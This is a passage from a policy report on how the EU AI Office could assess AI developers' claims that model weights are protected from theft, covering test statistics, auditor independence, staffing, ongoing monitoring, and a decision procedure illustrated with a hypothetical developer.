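Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*. The chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

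*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If the success rate were any higher, such a run of failures would happen less than 5% of the time. The last column of the table shows what the bound would mean if real attackers made ten independent attempts with the same chance of success.

| Failed attempts by testers | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance that at least one of ten real attempts succeeds, at that rate |
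|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 10 | 26% | 95% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 100 | 3% | 26% |
| 300 | 1% | 9.5% |

If each of the three scenarios in a DORA test counted as one attempt, three failed attempts alone would rule out only success rates above 63%. The true rate may be far below that bound, and other evidence, such as a sound encryption design, can justify a lower estimate.

#### Attempts are not independent

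The formula assumes that each attempt is independent of the others. But the same testers use the same tools, and if they don't know about a flaw, they will miss it on the thirtieth attempt as well as the first. Suppose three teams make ten attempts each, and all the attempts by any one team succeed or fail together. The 30 attempts then count as only three, and the upper bound rises from 9.5% to 63%. Hiring several teams with different methods is therefore better than paying one team to keep trying.

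#### Testers may be weaker than the attacker

The testers may also be weaker than the attacker named in the claim. Three testers working for 12 weeks put in 36 weeks of labour, while ten criminals working for six months put in about 260. The criminals can also bribe or threaten employees, which the European Central Bank says contracts with testers should forbid. If real attackers were three times as likely to succeed as the testers, a 9.5% bound on the testers' chance of success would imply a 28.5% bound for the attackers.

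#### How leg-ups help

Leg-ups partly compensate for this weakness and make each attempt more informative. Suppose the weights lie behind three barriers. If 30 attempts all end at the outermost barrier, they provide no evidence about the other two. The testers could instead make ten attempts at each barrier, starting just outside it. If all 30 fail, the bound for each barrier is about 26%. Multiplying the three bounds shows that an intruder would get through all three barriers at most 1.7% of the time, provided the barriers fail independently. Confidence in this result is lower, about 86%, because all three bounds have to be right.

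The same 30 attempts thus support a much stronger conclusion, unless one administrator can switch off all three barriers.

### Too few inspectors

These methods need skilled people. Before its enforcement powers took effect, the Commission said that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work on AI safety*). The EU's cybersecurity agency also provides support.

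The chairs of the Code's drafting wanted 100 people in the safety unit and 200 working on the AI Act as a whole. According to Lawfare, the think tank Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

A unit of forty people would have about four for each of the roughly ten companies that received questions about safety, and its staff also have to deal with biological weapons, manipulation and every other systemic risk. A DORA test needs a test manager and at least one deputy, so testing ten developers at the same time would occupy at least half the unit if nobody worked on two tests at once.

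The Office could test two or three developers a year, starting with those whose models would be most dangerous if stolen. It could also hire more people. Enlarging the unit from 40 to 100 people would cost €12 million a year if each new employee cost €200,000. This is small compared with what the companies spend on a single model, but money may not be the main obstacle. The chairs recommended higher pay, faster recruitment and direct approaches to leading experts, measures that helped the UK AI Security Institute attract people from the companies. Staff who come from a developer should not assess their former employer for some time.

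### Who pays the auditor?

Outside auditors could do some of the work, but a developer that chooses and pays its auditor can choose a lenient one next time. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes a field experiment with auditors who measured pollution at industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, in which each plant hired its own auditor, the auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true figures were typically higher.

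The experiment covered 473 plants, of which 233 moved to a new system, according to 3ie, an organisation that supports evaluations of development programmes. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to these 233 plants and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent agencies repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned a bonus for accuracy. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants polluted less.

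The researchers made these changes together, so the overall result does not show which one mattered most. Security is also harder to check than pollution, since a second auditor can't simply take another reading. But assigning auditors at random and paying them from a central fund would remove the same conflict of interest, and a second team could repeat part of an audit.

Repeating some audits would add a modest cost. If ten developers each needed a $1 million audit every year, having a second team repeat one of the ten in full would raise the total from $10 million to $11 million, or $1.1 million per developer. The supply of auditors is a bigger constraint. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time at organisations that specialise in evaluating the safety of advanced AI. With so few auditors to choose from, one assigned at random may have worked for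 a competitor or lack the right skills. The US FRONTIER Act would rely instead on the threat of losing a licence.

### Evidence that ages

An audit can become misleading within days or weeks. One simulated attack every three years is far too few for a company that replaces its main model several times in that period. The European Central Bank attributes the long interval to the cost and resources each test requires.

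Brundage and colleagues propose checking each part of a company as often as it changes. An auditor might examine the company's overall security once or twice a year, review a new model when training begins, and monitor settings automatically. Every night, for example, a program could compare the list of people approved to read the weights with the actual permissions and alert the auditor to any difference.

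Automatic monitoring is cheap to run, but the monitoring program needs access to sensitive systems, so an attacker could try to misuse it. It should therefore be allowed only to read the settings and send out the result. Each conclusion from a slower check should have an expiry date and conditions that would void it sooner.

### Keeping the files safe

An intelligence service that broke into the AI Office might find descriptions of every leading developer's defences and the known weaknesses in them. That could be more useful than breaking into any one company. The Office therefore needs to defend itself against the same attackers as the developers do, and this may be expensive for a public body.

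A regulator can also hold fewer secrets. Bank supervisors may ask for test reports that leave out sensitive information, which the European Commission defines to include anything attackers could readily use. The AI Office could similarly keep only the main argument and its own conclusions, and read detailed network plans and test results on the developer's premises. Brundage and colleagues note that companies negotiating mergers already use "clean rooms", isolated environments for examining confidential documents.

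Inspectors who read files on site have to travel, cannot easily compare two companies' files, and may reveal their suspicions by what they ask to see. The company could also change a file after the inspector has read it. To detect this, the inspector can record a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The company keeps the file, and the Office can later use the fingerprint to check that it has not changed.

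The EU's rules on proceedings do not make this arrangement the default. The European Commission requires companies to send information digitally except in exceptional circumstances. The rules do provide for a company accused of an infringement to read the file on the Commission's premises, but this does not reduce what the Commission stores. The Office could ask for less information and inspect the rest where it is held, but it would still need to obtain enough evidence to defend a fine in court.

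### Reaching a decision

The AI Act lets developers sell a model without first getting the AI Office's approval, so accepting a claim means only that the Office takes no further action for now. The Office should be more cautious about accepting claims for models that would be very dangerous if stolen, because nobody can recall a model once it has been stolen, whereas wrongly rejecting a claim causes only delay and expense.

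The Office could reach its decision by asking four questions in order:

1. **Does the claim cover enough?** It has to include every copy of the model that needs protection, and at least insiders and well-funded criminals. If it doesn't, the Office should reject it, however good the evidence for the narrower claim.
2. **Has any check contradicted it?** If a check finds an open route to the weights, the Office should reject the claim. If the company can block the route immediately while it works on a permanent repair, the Office can accept the claim with conditions.
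3. **Is there current evidence for every serious route, checked by someone who did not design the defences?** If not, the Office should ask for specific evidence by a fixed date. If the company refuses without a good reason, the Office should assume that the route is open and reject the claim.
4. **Does the strength of the evidence match the possible harm?** Records and an inspection may be enough for a model that few people would want to steal. For one that states would want, the Office should also expect a simulated attack. It can accept the claim with conditions if other measures keep the risk acceptable until the test. If they don't, it should reject the claim.

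If the answers are satisfactory, the Office can accept the claim until its expiry date. If it rejects the claim, it should explain why, so the company knows what to fix. The Office can then evaluate the model or use its other powers.

Larkfield's original claim would have reached the third question, because nobody knew whether an engineer could use the emergency account and delete the log. The Office would have asked for a test. Larkfield's narrower claim would have failed at the first question, because it left out the 46 insiders best placed to steal the model.

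Suppose Larkfield then repairs the log and the emergency account. An inspector could confirm both changes in an afternoon, but the evidence about the 40 researchers would still be weak. The Office could accept the revised claim on condition that the researchers do not run their own code beside the weights until Larkfield passes a series of unannounced exercises, monitored by observers it did not choose. If Larkfield lifted the restriction early, the acceptance would end.
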